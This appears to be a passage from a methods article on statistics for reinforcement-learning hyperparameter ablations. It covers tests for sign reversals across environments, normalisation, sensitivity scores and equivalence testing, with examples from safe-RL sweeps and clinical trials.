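With two environments, the test detects a sign change when the estimates have opposite signs and each is more than 1.64 standard errors from zero. Miller, Molinari and Stoye (2024) also recommend this rule in *Testing Sign Congruence Between Two Parameters*.

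The critical value rises with the number of environments because noise is more likely to produce a false reversal when there are more of them. A false reversal is most likely when a setting has a huge positive effect in one environment and no effect in the others. $Q^+$ is then sure to be large, so a false reversal requires only that noise in the other environments make $Q^-$ large enough.

If the setting has no effect in any environment, false reversals are much rarer, because noise must produce strong evidence in both directions. Miller and colleagues calculate that this happens only 0.5% of the time with two environments. The test therefore protects well against the mixed signs that chance often produces.

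That protection makes true reversals hard to detect. With two environments and equal, opposite effects, each effect must be about 2.9 times its standard error for the test to have 80% power. With three seeds per setting, each effect must be about 2.4 times the standard deviation of a single run. In one of Boos and colleagues' simulations, with five groups of patients and a true reversal, the ordinary test for differing effects was significant 77% of the time and the Gail–Simon test only 4%. A non-significant Gail–Simon result is therefore poor evidence that the effects have the same sign.

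The two tests can give different results, as they did when Bayman, Chaloner and Cowles (2014), in *Detecting Qualitative Interaction*, reanalysed a trial of cooling patients during brain surgery. Among men, 69% had a good outcome with cooling and 57% without it, while among women, 64% did with cooling and 66% without it. The test for any difference between the two effects gave a p-value of 0.03, but the Gail–Simon test gave one above 0.2. The data suggest that cooling helped men more than women, but not that it harmed women.

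For Tetteh and Fleming's results, with standard errors taken from their intervals, $T$ is 6.1 and the p-value for a reversal between the three MetaDrive settings is 0.02. However, they calculated the intervals by resampling seeds, which understates the standard error when there are few seeds. Correcting for this reduces $T$ to 4.1 and raises the p-value to 0.054.

Another reason for caution is that when Tetteh and Fleming trained a second set of agents with the same effective configuration, the catastrophe rates differed from the first set's by 7 to 8 points in each setting. Also, on Hard, 28.6% of episodes with CLIP had no cost and almost no return, compared with 5.2% for PPOLag, so some of the safety improvement may come from cars that barely drive.

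### Differences that depend on the scale

Some differences between environments disappear when the researcher measures the effect on another scale. If a setting raises the return from 20 to 30 in one environment and from 100 to 150 in another, the gains are 10 and 50 points, but both are 50%. The log ratio, which is the natural logarithm of the new return divided by the old one, is about 0.41 in both environments.

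In the first CRAX sweep, lowering PPOLag's clip from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the return by 3 points on Point Goal, 56 on Point Push and 71 on Reacher Reach. The log ratios of the returns are 0.09, 1.17 and 1.05, so the relative effects on Point Push and Reacher Reach are similar, but the one on Point Goal is much smaller. One likely reason is that agents on Point Goal have little room to improve, since even PPO without a constraint gets only 36.6 there.

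Changing the scale can't remove a true reversal. If the mean return rises from 20 to 30 in one environment and falls from 100 to 80 in another, the logarithms of those means also rise and fall. The same is true of any other scale that gives higher mean returns higher scores.

The sign of an effect can depend on how the researcher averages returns across seeds. Suppose one setting gives returns of 10, 10 and 70, and another gives 25 three times. The first has the higher mean, 30 against 25, but averaging the logarithms favours the second, because the first setting's geometric mean is 19. Where some runs fail, authors should therefore state whether they took logarithms before or after averaging. Logarithms are undefined for negative returns, such as PPOSauté's on Point Push.

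Changing the scale on which an effect is measured can change a test's conclusion even when the estimates keep their signs. Boos and colleagues give results from Gail and Simon's paper, where the treatment effect was measured on two scales in four groups of patients. The effect was positive in one group and negative in three on both scales. The Gail–Simon p-value is 0.088 for the difference in the proportion of patients free of disease after three years, and 0.030 for the logarithm of the relative hazard, which compares the rates at which the disease returns.

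The p-value also depends on the choice of test. When *Simultaneous directional inference* (2023) applies a newer test to the same data, the p-value falls from 0.088 to 0.040. Researchers should choose both the scale and the test before they see the results, since otherwise they can keep trying combinations until one is significant.

### Aspirin and astrological signs

The best-known example of a false reversal comes from ISIS-2, a large trial of aspirin for heart attacks. According to *The perils and pitfalls of subgroup analysis*, published by Testing Treatments, the editors of *The Lancet* wanted a table showing aspirin's effect in different groups of patients. The researchers agreed on condition that the table's first line compared patients by astrological sign.

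A table from CTSU, a clinical trials unit in Oxford, gives the numbers of deaths within 35 days:

| Astrological sign | Aspirin | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 |
| All patients | 804 | 1,016 |

In one trial, aspirin appeared to have no effect on patients born under Libra or Gemini, or even to harm them slightly. SHEU's *astrology aspirin and your heart* quotes the trial's report of a 9% increase in mortality in this group, with a standard error of 13 points.

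Chance can easily explain this. If aspirin reduced deaths by the same 21% under every star sign, with about 150 deaths per sign, there would be roughly a 60% chance that it looked harmful in at least one.

The Gail–Simon test gives no significant evidence of a reversal here, because the 9% increase is only 0.7 standard errors from zero. The ordinary test for a difference can more easily give a false positive. Comparing Libra and Gemini with the other ten star signs gives a p-value below 0.01, which would look convincing if someone had chosen those two in advance. But there are 66 ways to choose two star signs from twelve, and after a Bonferroni correction for that many comparisons, the difference is no longer significant.

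### P3O's growth factor

The most striking reversal in the second CRAX sweep involves P3O's growth factor, which sets how quickly its penalty weight $\kappa$ rises. Each entry gives the mean return, then the mean cost:

| Growth factor | Point Goal | Point Push | Reacher Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 33.2 / 25.2 | 63.3 / 26.2 | 39.9 / 30.4 |
| 1.1 (base) | 34.5 / 25.2 | 47.9 / 25.3 | 31.4 / 25.4 |
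| 1.3 | 33.8 / 24.5 | 28.8 / 22.5 | 67.5 / 21.1 |

Raising the factor from 1.05 to 1.3 cuts the return by more than half on Point Push (log ratio −0.79), increases it by 69% on Reacher Reach (0.53), and barely changes it on Point Goal (0.02). This comparison leaves out the base cell, which P3O's other row also uses.

With three seeds per setting, the standard error of a log ratio is about 0.82 times the relative standard deviation of single runs (their standard deviation divided by their mean). The CRAX seed study suggests a relative standard deviation of about 7% for Point Goal and 42% for Point Push. Tomilin and colleagues don't give a separate figure for Reacher Reach. The average over all eight environments corresponds to about 17%, but Reacher Reach could be as noisy as the hard environments.

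The difference between the effects on Point Push and Reacher Reach is significant in either case, with p-values of 0.0004 for average noise and 0.007 for high noise. Cochran's $Q$ also finds that the effects vary, with p-values of 0.0001 and 0.02. The Gail–Simon test is less clear:

| Noise on Reacher Reach | Point Push, standard errors from zero | Reacher Reach, standard errors from zero | $T$ | p-value |
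|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (17%) | −2.3 | 3.8 | 5.3 | 0.03 |
| High (42%) | −2.3 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 0.13 |

With average noise, $T$ is above 4.23, so the test detects a reversal. If the standard deviation is above about 32%, the test no longer detects one, and the growth factor might have no effect on Reacher Reach.

The other P3O results suggest that the noise on Reacher Reach could be high. P3O's five configurations in the second sweep have mean returns there between 31.4 and 76.5. If none of the settings mattered, that spread would imply a standard deviation of about 60% for single runs. Some of the spread may come from the settings, so 60% is probably too high. But the unchanged base configuration's return differed more between this sweep and the ten-seed results than P3O's return did between growth factors of 1.05 and 1.3, although a difference in protocol may explain that.

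Another problem is that this row stood out only after someone had looked at all nine. With a Bonferroni correction for nine rows, the p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.26. The correction would be larger still if it included the 19 rows of the first sweep. The correction is fairly strict, because the Gail–Simon test rarely gives a false positive when a setting has no effect in any environment. But a setting could quite plausibly have an effect in only one environment, and the false positive rate for each row can then approach 5%.

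The noise on Point Push is also uncertain. Repeats of the base configurations suggested a standard deviation of about 10 points, which is lower than 42% of P3O's mean. A standard deviation of 10 points on Point Push and average noise on Reacher Reach give a p-value of 0.0006, or 0.005 after correcting for nine rows. If noise on Reacher Reach is high, the p-value stays at 0.13 however precise the Point Push result is. More seeds on Reacher Reach would therefore help most.

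The effect on cost is more consistent. Raising the growth factor from 1.05 to 1.3 lowers the cost in all three environments, by 0.7 on Point Goal, 3.7 on Point Push and 9.3 on Reacher Reach. We would expect this from the update rule. P3O also has a decrease factor of 0.9. If $\kappa$ shrinks by 10% after each update under the limit, it can hold steady only when the agent is over the limit in about 68% of updates with a growth factor of 1.05, or about 29% with a growth factor of 1.3.

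The costs also affect which setting a user should prefer. In every environment, the average cost is over the limit of 25 with a factor of 1.05 and under it with 1.3. Some of these margins are tiny, but a user choosing between the two who must respect the limit would choose 1.3 each time, even on Point Push, where its return is much lower.

### The entropy bonus in FOCOPS

The first CRAX sweep contains stronger evidence of a reversal. It varies the entropy coefficient, which sets the size of the entropy bonus. These are FOCOPS's mean returns:

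| Entropy coefficient | Point Goal | Point Push | Reacher Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.4 | 53.5 | 22.8 |
| 0.005 (base) | 36.8 | 50.3 | 112.9 |
| 0.02 | 32.7 | 29.3 | 111.5 |

Raising the hyperparameter from 0 to 0.02 lowers the return on Point Goal and Point Push but multiplies it by almost five on Reacher Reach. With the seed study's noise levels, and high noise on Reacher Reach, $T$ is 8.6 and the p-value is 0.005. The p-value rises to 0.14 after correcting for all 28 rows in the two sweeps.

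But the repeated base configurations suggest that the standard deviation of returns on Point Goal is much smaller than this, at about 0.9 points. With that estimate, the drop of 4.7 points is more than six standard errors, $T$ rises to 21, and the reversal remains significant after correcting for 28 rows.

The other methods also do much better on Reacher Reach with a coefficient of 0.02 than with none. PPOLag improves from 11.8 to 117.3, PPOPID from 11.0 to 110.5, and P3O from 29.4 to 65.8. Their returns also rise on the other two environments, where FOCOPS's returns drop, so that drop is specific to FOCOPS. FOCOPS's costs stay between 22.1 and 26.4, so extra risk doesn't explain the pattern.

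Tomilin and colleagues describe FOCOPS as the least sensitive method, apart from its result on Reacher Reach without the bonus. The base coefficient of 0.005 gives the highest return on Reacher Reach and is within 0.6 points of the best on Point Goal and 3.2 on Point Push, so the reversal doesn't mean that users have to tune the coefficient for each environment. Moving between two extreme values can have opposite effects in different environments even when a value in between works well in all of them.

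### Shrinking the estimates or predicting the reversal

Most possible reversals have weaker evidence than this one. One response is to treat the environments as related and pull each estimate towards their average, which statisticians call shrinkage. In a hierarchical model, the true effects come from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\tau$, and the adjusted estimate for environment $i$ is

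$$\hat D + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \text{SE}_i^2}\,(D_i - \hat D),$$

where $\hat D$ is the estimated average effect. Noisy estimates move a long way towards the average, and precise ones hardly move.

In the invented ablation, the estimate of $\tau$ is zero, so all three effects shrink to their average, which is also zero. If ten seeds per setting had given the same effects of 3, −4 and 1, the squared standard error would be 5 and the estimate of $\tau^2$ would be 8. The adjusted effects would be about 1.8, −2.5 and 0.6, which are almost 40% smaller but still mixed in sign.

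The case for shrinkage is that true reversals are probably uncommon. Bayman and colleagues cite the statistician Richard Peto's view that effects commonly differ in size but are less likely to differ in sign. If that also holds for hyperparameters, a surprising result in one environment is more likely to be exaggerated than accurate. Shrinkage then gives better estimates on average and reduces the risk of being misled by the most extreme of many results.

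A drawback of shrinkage is that the adjusted effects depend on $\tau$, which three environments are too few to determine. For P3O's growth factor with high noise on Reacher Reach, the method used by Boos and colleagues gives a $\tau$ of about 0.6 on the logarithmic scale. The 55% loss on Point Push then shrinks to 46%, and the 69% gain on Reacher Reach also shrinks to 46%. If previous ablations had suggested a $\tau$ of 0.2, the adjusted effects would be a 20% loss and an 11% gain. Shrinkage can also hide a real reversal when one environment works differently from the rest.

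A reader can instead trust a reversal if someone predicted it beforehand from a mechanism, such as the trade-off between a setting's benefit and the return lost by being more cautious. A prediction that names the setting, the environments and the signs needs no correction for other rows. With two named environments, each effect only has to be at least 1.64 standard errors from zero in the predicted direction. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* similarly recommends, for medicine, giving more weight to a difference between groups if it comes from one of a few comparisons chosen in advance.

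The prediction has to come before the results, because explanations are easy to find afterwards. Tomilin and colleagues observed that every method noticeably exceeds the cost limit during training on Point Push, since the agent has to discover which behaviours are unsafe. A fast-growing penalty might therefore become so large that the agent stops trying to push the block, which could explain why P3O's return falls there. If the return had risen instead, one could have argued that the penalty teaches the agent to avoid hazards early, leaving more time to learn to push.

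These two approaches can be combined. Bayman and colleagues describe a model by Dixon and Simon that shrinks the differences between groups of patients, but they note that Dixon and Simon would exempt any group that was of special interest in advance. In an ablation, a researcher could similarly exempt an environment where a mechanism predicts the opposite sign. For P3O, the researcher would write down the expected signs for Point Push and Reacher Reach now, then test them only on new seeds, because the existing runs suggested the idea.

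## Summarising one setting across several environments

Few papers test each row of an ablation for a reversal. More often, they report each setting's average over environments. That average helps someone who must choose one value to use on all robots, but it depends on how the researcher normalises the returns and can hide effects that differ between environments.

### Putting returns on a common scale

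Unconstrained PPO collects about 37 points on Point Goal and 8,262 in Walker Pathway. In a plain average of the two, a 1% change in Walker Pathway would outweigh the entire return on Point Goal. Researchers therefore normalise, which means rescaling each environment's returns to a similar range before averaging. There are several ways to do this:

- **Ratio to the best.** *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides the scores in each environment by the highest score that any method reached there.
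- **Percentile range.** Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, set the 5th percentile of all results in an environment to 0 and the 95th to 1.
- **Rank within a pool.** *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* pools the results of all algorithms and settings in an environment, then replaces each return with the share of the pool that lies below it.

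A ratio of returns depends on where zero is. Returns of 20 and 30 have a ratio of 0.67, but if the environment also gave a survival bonus of 100 points per episode, the returns would be 120 and 130, with a ratio of 0.92. Ratios also aren't meaningful when returns are negative. Percentiles avoid both problems, and they depend less on a single extreme result than the minimum and maximum do. In *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026) set a score of 1 at the 95th percentile of runs pooled over all algorithms, so that no single algorithm or lucky run determines the scale.

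Ranks ignore the size of a difference. Among the 23 configurations in the second CRAX sweep, an improvement from 33.8 to 34.5 on Point Goal moves a configuration up eight places, while an improvement from 81.2 to 120.7 on Reacher Reach moves it up only one.

The choice can change which setting wins. These are the averages for P3O's growth factor over the three CRAX environments:

| Normalisation | 1.05 | 1.1 (base) | 1.3 |
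|---|---|---|---|
| None (mean return) | **45.5** | 37.9 | 43.4 |
| Ratio to the best of the three settings | **0.85** | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 5th to 95th percentile of the 23 configurations | **0.77** | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Rank among the 23 configurations | 0.42 | **0.43** | 0.33 |
| Lowest to highest of the three settings | 0.41 | **0.52** | 0.49 |

The base setting wins in the last row because that scale gives a difference of 1.3 points on Point Goal the same weight as one of 34.5 points on Point Push. The 1.3-point difference is within the noise, so noise partly determines which setting wins. Authors should choose the normalisation before they see the results, and say which results went into the pool.

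In safe reinforcement learning, anyone summarising a setting across environments also has to decide whether to include infeasible results in the pool. The highest return on Reacher Reach in the second sweep, 194.4, comes from a PPOSauté setting with about four times the allowed cost. If that result defines the top of the scale, it squeezes the feasible results together near the bottom. For this reason, Tomilin and colleagues leave unconstrained PPO out of the denominator when they calculate reward efficiency, which is the average return over training divided by the best final return.

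### An average and the effects behind it

Suppose raising a setting changes the return from 20 to 30 in environment A and from 30 to 20 in environment B. Here are the ratios to the best return:

| Setting | Environment A | Environment B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| High | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

The average effect is zero, as it would be for a setting that did nothing, but choosing the wrong value for an environment reduces the return by a third.

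The average percentage change depends on which setting is the base. With the low setting as the base, the change is +50% in A and −33% in B, so the high setting looks 8% better on average. If the high setting were the base, the low one would look 8% better. Log ratios avoid this, because 0.41 and −0.41 average to zero whichever setting is the base.

An average should therefore be reported alongside the effect in each environment, with a confidence interval for each effect. When P3O's growth factor rises from 1.05 to 1.3, the return falls by more than half in one environment and rises by 69% in another, but the log ratios average to −0.08, equivalent to a loss of only 8%.

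### The interquartile mean and the stratified bootstrap

The usual advice on averaging over environments comes from Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They ran five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then drew smaller samples of those runs to measure how much a published average would vary. A few games with huge scores can dominate the mean. Those scores don't distort the median over games, but the median also stays the same if an algorithm scores zero on nearly half the games. It also took 50 to 100 runs to estimate well.

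Agarwal and colleagues recommend pooling the normalised scores of all runs in all environments and reporting their interquartile mean. To estimate its uncertainty, they recommend a stratified bootstrap. This repeatedly resamples the runs within each environment, keeping the number of runs from each environment fixed, and recalculates the interquartile mean each time. The middle 95% of these means form the 95% confidence interval.

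Bootstrap intervals were too narrow in tests with only three runs per environment. Patterson and colleagues needed about 20 runs for an accurate bootstrap interval in an example with DQN on Puddle World.

The interquartile mean can leave out individual failed runs, and it can also hide a setting's failure in an entire environment. With eight environments and ten seeds in each, such a failure produces ten terrible scores out of 80, all in the lowest quarter, which the interquartile mean discards. Applied to costs, it would also discard the worst violations. The optimality gap, which Agarwal and colleagues suggest reporting as well, averages each run's shortfall from a target score, so failures count in full.

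Neither tool gives information about other environments. In the example with opposite effects, suppose single runs have a standard deviation of 0.42 on the normalised scale and each setting has 100 seeds. The 95% interval for the average effect over A and B would be narrow, about ±0.08, but the effect in a third environment could be 0.33 in either direction. To generalise, the researcher has to treat the environments as the sample. With two effects, 0.33 and −0.33, the 95% interval for the average is ±4.2, on a scale where the best return is 1.

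A much larger study shows how much conclusions can depend on which environments are chosen. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets of recorded data, without the agents acting in the environment during training. They then drew random subsets from the 57 continuous-control datasets, in which the agents mostly control simulated robots. The winning algorithm on a subset of ten datasets differed from the winner on the full collection about 25% of the time. With 20 datasets, it differed about 15% of the time.

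### The sensitivity score

Adkins and colleagues designed a score for how much an algorithm relies on separate tuning for each environment. Write $\Gamma(e,h)$ for the normalised score of setting $h$ in environment $e$, and $E$ for the number of environments. The sensitivity is

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{E}\sum_e \max_h \Gamma(e,h) \;-\; \max_h \frac{1}{E}\sum_e \Gamma(e,h).$$

The first term is the average score when each environment uses its own best setting. The second is the average score of the best single setting. In the example with opposite effects, the sensitivity is 1 − 0.83 = 0.17, while a hyperparameter with no effect would have a sensitivity of zero. Sensitivity therefore reveals a conflict between environments that the average effect does not.

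Adkins and colleagues applied it to PPO and six variants that normalise different quantities during training. They tested five values for each of four hyperparameters, 625 settings in all, in five simulated locomotion environments. They ran each combination of algorithm, setting and environment 200 times, for a total of more than 4.3 million training runs. Three of the variants normalise the advantage, which estimates how much better an action is than the policy's average. All three improved tuned performance but also increased sensitivity, and for two of them sensitivity rose more than performance did.

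They measured performance by the average return during learning, which also rewards fast learning. They excluded settings that diverged in more than 10% of runs, and averaged the others over the runs that didn't diverge. Leaving out diverged runs is reasonable for a grid with such extreme values, but a safety study should count them.

The P3O growth factor gives these ratios to the best return:

| Growth factor | Point Goal | Point Push | Reacher Reach | Mean |
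|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| 1.1 (base) | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| 1.3 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

The best setting in each environment scores 1 by definition, and the best single setting averages 0.85, so the sensitivity is about 0.15. A user who had to choose one growth factor for all three environments would lose 15% of the best return on average.

That number depends heavily on the normalisation. It would be 0.07 with the percentile range from the earlier table, 0.23 with ranks, and 0.48 with the lowest-to-highest range. Sensitivities from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same scale and pool.

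The sensitivity score also depends on which environments are included. Without Point Goal, where all three settings do about equally well, it rises to 0.20. It falls to 0.01 without Point Push and to 0.02 without Reacher Reach, so nearly all of the sensitivity comes from the conflict between Point Push and Reacher Reach. Adkins and colleagues warn that someone could make an algorithm look less sensitive by adding easy environments. In their own data, leaving out any one of the five environments mostly preserved how the variants compared with plain PPO, but they limit their findings to the environments they tested.

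The score measures whether one value can serve all the tested environments, so a setting can have a large effect and still score low. Lowering PPOLag's clip from 0.3 to 0.1 more than triples its return on Point Push, yet its sensitivity to the clip is zero because 0.1 is the best value in all three environments. The entropy coefficient in FOCOPS showed the strongest evidence of a reversal, but its score is only 0.03 because the middle value works well in every environment. Readers can see what a user loses by keeping the default by comparing its average with that of the best single setting. For PPOLag's clip, the default of 0.3 averages only 0.52.

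### A positive score from noise alone

The sensitivity score can't be negative, so noise pushes it upward. Even if all settings have the same true return, noise will usually make a different one look best in each environment.

Suppose there are $K$ equivalent settings, $E$ environments and $n$ seeds per cell, and single runs have a standard deviation of $s$ as a share of the mean. Each cell then has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n}$. The highest of the $K$ cells in an environment exceeds the true mean by $m_K\,s/\sqrt{n}$ on average, where $m_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws. Averaging a setting over $E$ environments shrinks its standard error by a factor of $\sqrt{E}$, so the best single setting exceeds the true mean by less. The difference is the expected score:

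$$\mathbb{E}[\Phi] = m_K\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}\left(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{E}}\right).$$

For three settings, $m_K$ is about 0.85. With three environments, three seeds and a standard deviation of 0.42, as in the hard CRAX environments, the expected score is about 0.09 even if the setting has no effect. This assumes that scores are divided by the true mean. Dividing by the highest observed return instead gives roughly 0.07, because that return is usually an overestimate. Ten seeds would reduce the 0.09 to about 0.05.

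Testing more settings increases the bias. With 625 equivalent settings, five environments and the same noise, the expected score would be about 0.05 even with 200 runs per cell. The bias in Adkins and colleagues' experiment is probably smaller, because most settings in such a wide grid are too far from the best to rank first by chance.

In DQN tests with ten or fewer seeds, *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* found that choosing the best setting separately for each environment produced several times more bias than choosing one setting across environments. Omi and colleagues found that among the best quarter of settings for an algorithm and dataset, scores varied about as much between settings as between seeds. The top setting in one environment may therefore rank first by chance.

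For P3O's growth factor, the expected score from noise alone is about 0.03 to 0.05, because Point Goal is much less noisy than the other two environments. The observed score of 0.15 is at least three times that, but an average doesn't show how often noise would produce a score that high or higher. Anyone with the individual returns could find out by shuffling the runs between settings within each environment, recalculating the score, and repeating this many times. Choosing the winners with half the seeds and scoring them with the other half would give an average score of zero if the settings were equivalent, but this isn't practical with three seeds.

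### Removing infeasible cells

All of these calculations leave out cost. For P3O's growth factor, only 1.3 keeps the cost under the limit of 25, although the base exceeds it only slightly, at 25.2, 25.3 and 25.4. If we remove the infeasible cells, 1.3 is the only setting left, and the sensitivity falls from 0.15 to zero.

However, that result depends on cost differences too small for three seeds to resolve. If we accept costs up to 25.5, the base becomes feasible in all three environments, while 1.05 becomes feasible only on Point Goal. The best single setting that is feasible everywhere is then 1.3, and the sensitivity rises from 0 to 0.14. Because half a unit of cost can change the sensitivity this much, it isn't a sound basis for a claim, and authors should report how it varies with the tolerance.

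PPOSauté's budget discount is a more extreme case. A discount of 0.95 gives the highest return in all three environments, so the sensitivity is zero, but it breaks the cost limit in all of them. After we remove the infeasible cells, 0.999 is the best value in all three, so the sensitivity is still zero, although two of the three returns are negative. Tomilin and colleagues, however, call PPOSauté the most sensitive method in their sweep because of this discount.

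### One setting for all environments

*The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* doesn't measure what a researcher could gain by tuning separately in each environment. It requires every algorithm to use a single setting. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run every setting in every environment with a few seeds, such as three.
2. Normalise the returns by rank.
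3. Select the setting with the highest average over the environments.
4. Train that setting again with many seeds, such as 100, and report the new results.

Three seeds per environment are more useful here than in an ordinary ablation because the setting is selected by its average across environments. With six environments, each average includes 18 runs. Reporting only the new runs then avoids maximisation bias.

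In simulations with the four algorithms and six control tasks described earlier, the procedure put the algorithms in the correct overall order in all 10,000 simulated papers, using three seeds for selection and 250 for the final runs. Tuning for each environment with ten seeds took more computing time (2,208 hours against 1,762) and often gave wrong rankings. These ranking results aren't directly comparable, because the first is for the order averaged over environments and the second is for the order within each environment. Conclusions about individual environments were still less reliable under the benchmark.

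The setting with the best average across environments can still do badly in some of them. For DeepQ, a variant of DQN with a different loss, the selected setting did worse than random actions in Cliff World and Lunar Lander, although the algorithm had looked reliable in both when tuned separately for each. Similarly, in a safe reinforcement learning study, the setting with the best average might violate the cost limit in one environment. The benchmark can instead compare settings by their worst result in any environment and select the one whose worst result is best, which may be a better rule for safety.

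Tuning on only some of the environments was much less reliable. In the simulated papers, choosing settings on two of the six environments with three seeds, then evaluating them on all six, gave the correct order only about 40% of the time.

These experiments also show why an algorithm can be insensitive to a hyperparameter within each environment but sensitive to it across environments. DQN works about equally well over a range of step sizes on Cartpole, and over another range on Puddle World. But the two ranges barely overlap, so a step size that suits one task usually does badly on the other. Someone who swept the step size separately in each environment would see two fairly flat curves and might conclude that the choice hardly matters.

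This conclusion also depends on which environments are tested. On Acrobot, Cartpole and Mountain Car, which are often tested together, DQN looks insensitive to the step size both within and across environments. The conflict between environments appears when Puddle World is added. Within Lunar Lander itself, the return depends strongly on the step size.

### The most influential hyperparameter

Omi and colleagues used their 162,864 policies to measure which hyperparameters matter most. They usually tried 200 combinations of values for each algorithm and dataset, then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between each hyperparameter and the score. Spearman's correlation is 1 if the score always rises with the hyperparameter, −1 if it always falls, and near 0 if there is no consistent trend. They took its absolute value, $|\rho_h|$, and divided by the total over all the algorithm's hyperparameters:

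$$s_h = \frac{|\rho_h|}{\sum_j |\rho_j|}.$$

One to three hyperparameters usually accounted for most of the total influence, but they often differed between continuous-control environments. For ACT, an algorithm that predicts short sequences of actions, the learning rate had the most influence overall, but the action horizon mattered more in several environments. On Atari games, the learning rate had the most influence for every algorithm. An ablation of a single hyperparameter in three continuous-control environments could therefore easily miss the one that matters most in a fourth.

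Good values still overlapped somewhat between environments. Omi and colleagues set each default to the hyperparameter's median among the top 10% of trials, then tested these defaults on held-out environments. The interquartile mean rose from 0.47 to 0.70, where 1 corresponds to the policy that generated the data. Full tuning reached 0.93, so the new defaults achieved about half of its gain without any tuning on those environments.

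Absolute correlations are biased upward, much like the sensitivity score. With 200 independent trials, a hyperparameter with no effect would have a median absolute correlation of about 0.05. BCQ on Atari had about 150 trials per game, which raises this figure to 0.055. All of its hyperparameters except the learning rate had medians between 0.066 and 0.079, so the order of importance among them may be mostly noise.

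The absolute value also removes the sign. Two environments with correlations of 0.5 and 0.5, where raising the hyperparameter tends to help in both, have the same average absolute correlation as two with 0.5 and −0.5, where it tends to help in one and hurt in the other. Omi and colleagues treat the direction as secondary because they want to know which hyperparameters are worth tuning, but the direction is essential for judging whether one value can serve every environment.

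The rank correlations between P3O's growth factor and return are 0.5 on Point Goal, −1 on Point Push and 0.5 on Reacher Reach. Their average is zero, and the average of their absolute values is 0.67. With only three values of the growth factor, randomly ordered returns would also give an average absolute correlation of 0.67, so this figure is not evidence of a strong influence.

A rank correlation can also miss a strong effect that changes direction within the tested range. If the return is highest in the middle and falls equally on both sides, the correlation is zero. *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters* (2026) used Shapley values, which divide a result among the choices that contributed to it, and found pronounced U-shaped effects on HalfCheetah. On the simpler InvertedPendulum task, most hyperparameter values worked about equally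 well. Plotting return and cost against the hyperparameter separately for each environment would show the direction and shape of such effects.

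## What it takes to say that a method is insensitive

A hyperparameter can look unimportant because it has little effect, or because the experiment was too noisy to measure its effect. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, warn medical researchers against confusing the two. One of their examples is a trial that compared the drug octreotide with an injection treatment for bleeding veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but recruited only 100. This gave the trial a 5% chance of detecting the smallest difference they considered worthwhile, no higher than its false-positive rate. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

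Many non-significant results can also hide a consistent effect. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Only five found a significant benefit, but together the trials showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. Similarly, an ablation could find no significant effect in any of eight environments even if the setting matters in all of them.

No experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero, but one with enough seeds can rule out effects large enough to matter.

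### Two one-sided tests

An ordinary significance test assumes there is no effect and looks for evidence against that assumption, whereas an equivalence test starts by assuming the effect is large. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) describes the standard version, which drug regulators needed to decide whether a generic drug reaches the bloodstream in the same amount as the original.

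The researcher first chooses a margin $m$, the largest difference that would not matter. If $\theta$ is the true difference between two settings, the hypotheses are

$$H_0:\ \theta \le -m \ \text{ or }\ \theta \ge m, \qquad H_1:\ -m < \theta < m.$$

She then tests each half of $H_0$ separately. With an observed difference $D$ and standard error SE, the test statistics are

$$t_L = \frac{D+m}{\text{SE}}, \qquad t_U = \frac{m-D}{\text{SE}}.$$

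If both $t_L$ and $t_U$ exceed the one-sided 5% critical value, a researcher can claim that the two settings are equivalent within the margin. Suppose the base setting returns 30, another setting returns 31, single runs have a standard deviation of 5, and each setting has 50 seeds. The standard error of the difference is then 1. With a margin of 3 points, $t_L = (1 + 3)/1 = 4$ and $t_U = (3 - 1)/1 = 2$. Both exceed the critical value of 1.66, so she can claim equivalence within 3 points.

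Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin gives the same answer. Here the interval runs from −0.7 to 2.7, which is inside the margin of −3 to 3. The interval is 90% because each of the two one-sided tests leaves out 5% at one end. The chance of wrongly claiming insensitivity is still at most 5%, because the true effect can't lie beyond both ends of the margin at once.

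Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, points out that combining this test with the ordinary one gives four possible outcomes. These invented results show all four, with a margin of 3 and a standard deviation of 5:

| Difference | Seeds per setting | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | −0.7 to 2.7 | −1.0 to 3.0 | equivalent, no significant difference |
| 1 | 310 | 0.3 to 1.7 | 0.2 to 1.8 | equivalent, with a small real difference |
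| 6 | 50 | 4.3 to 7.7 | 4.0 to 8.0 | different, not equivalent |
| 1 | 10 | −2.9 to 4.9 | −3.7 to 5.7 | undetermined |

A significant effect therefore doesn't rule out insensitivity, as the second row shows. Small ablations typically produce the result in the last row, which authors often report as "no effect". Lakens found that phrase in 108 articles in one psychology journal, almost all of which based it on a non-significant result.

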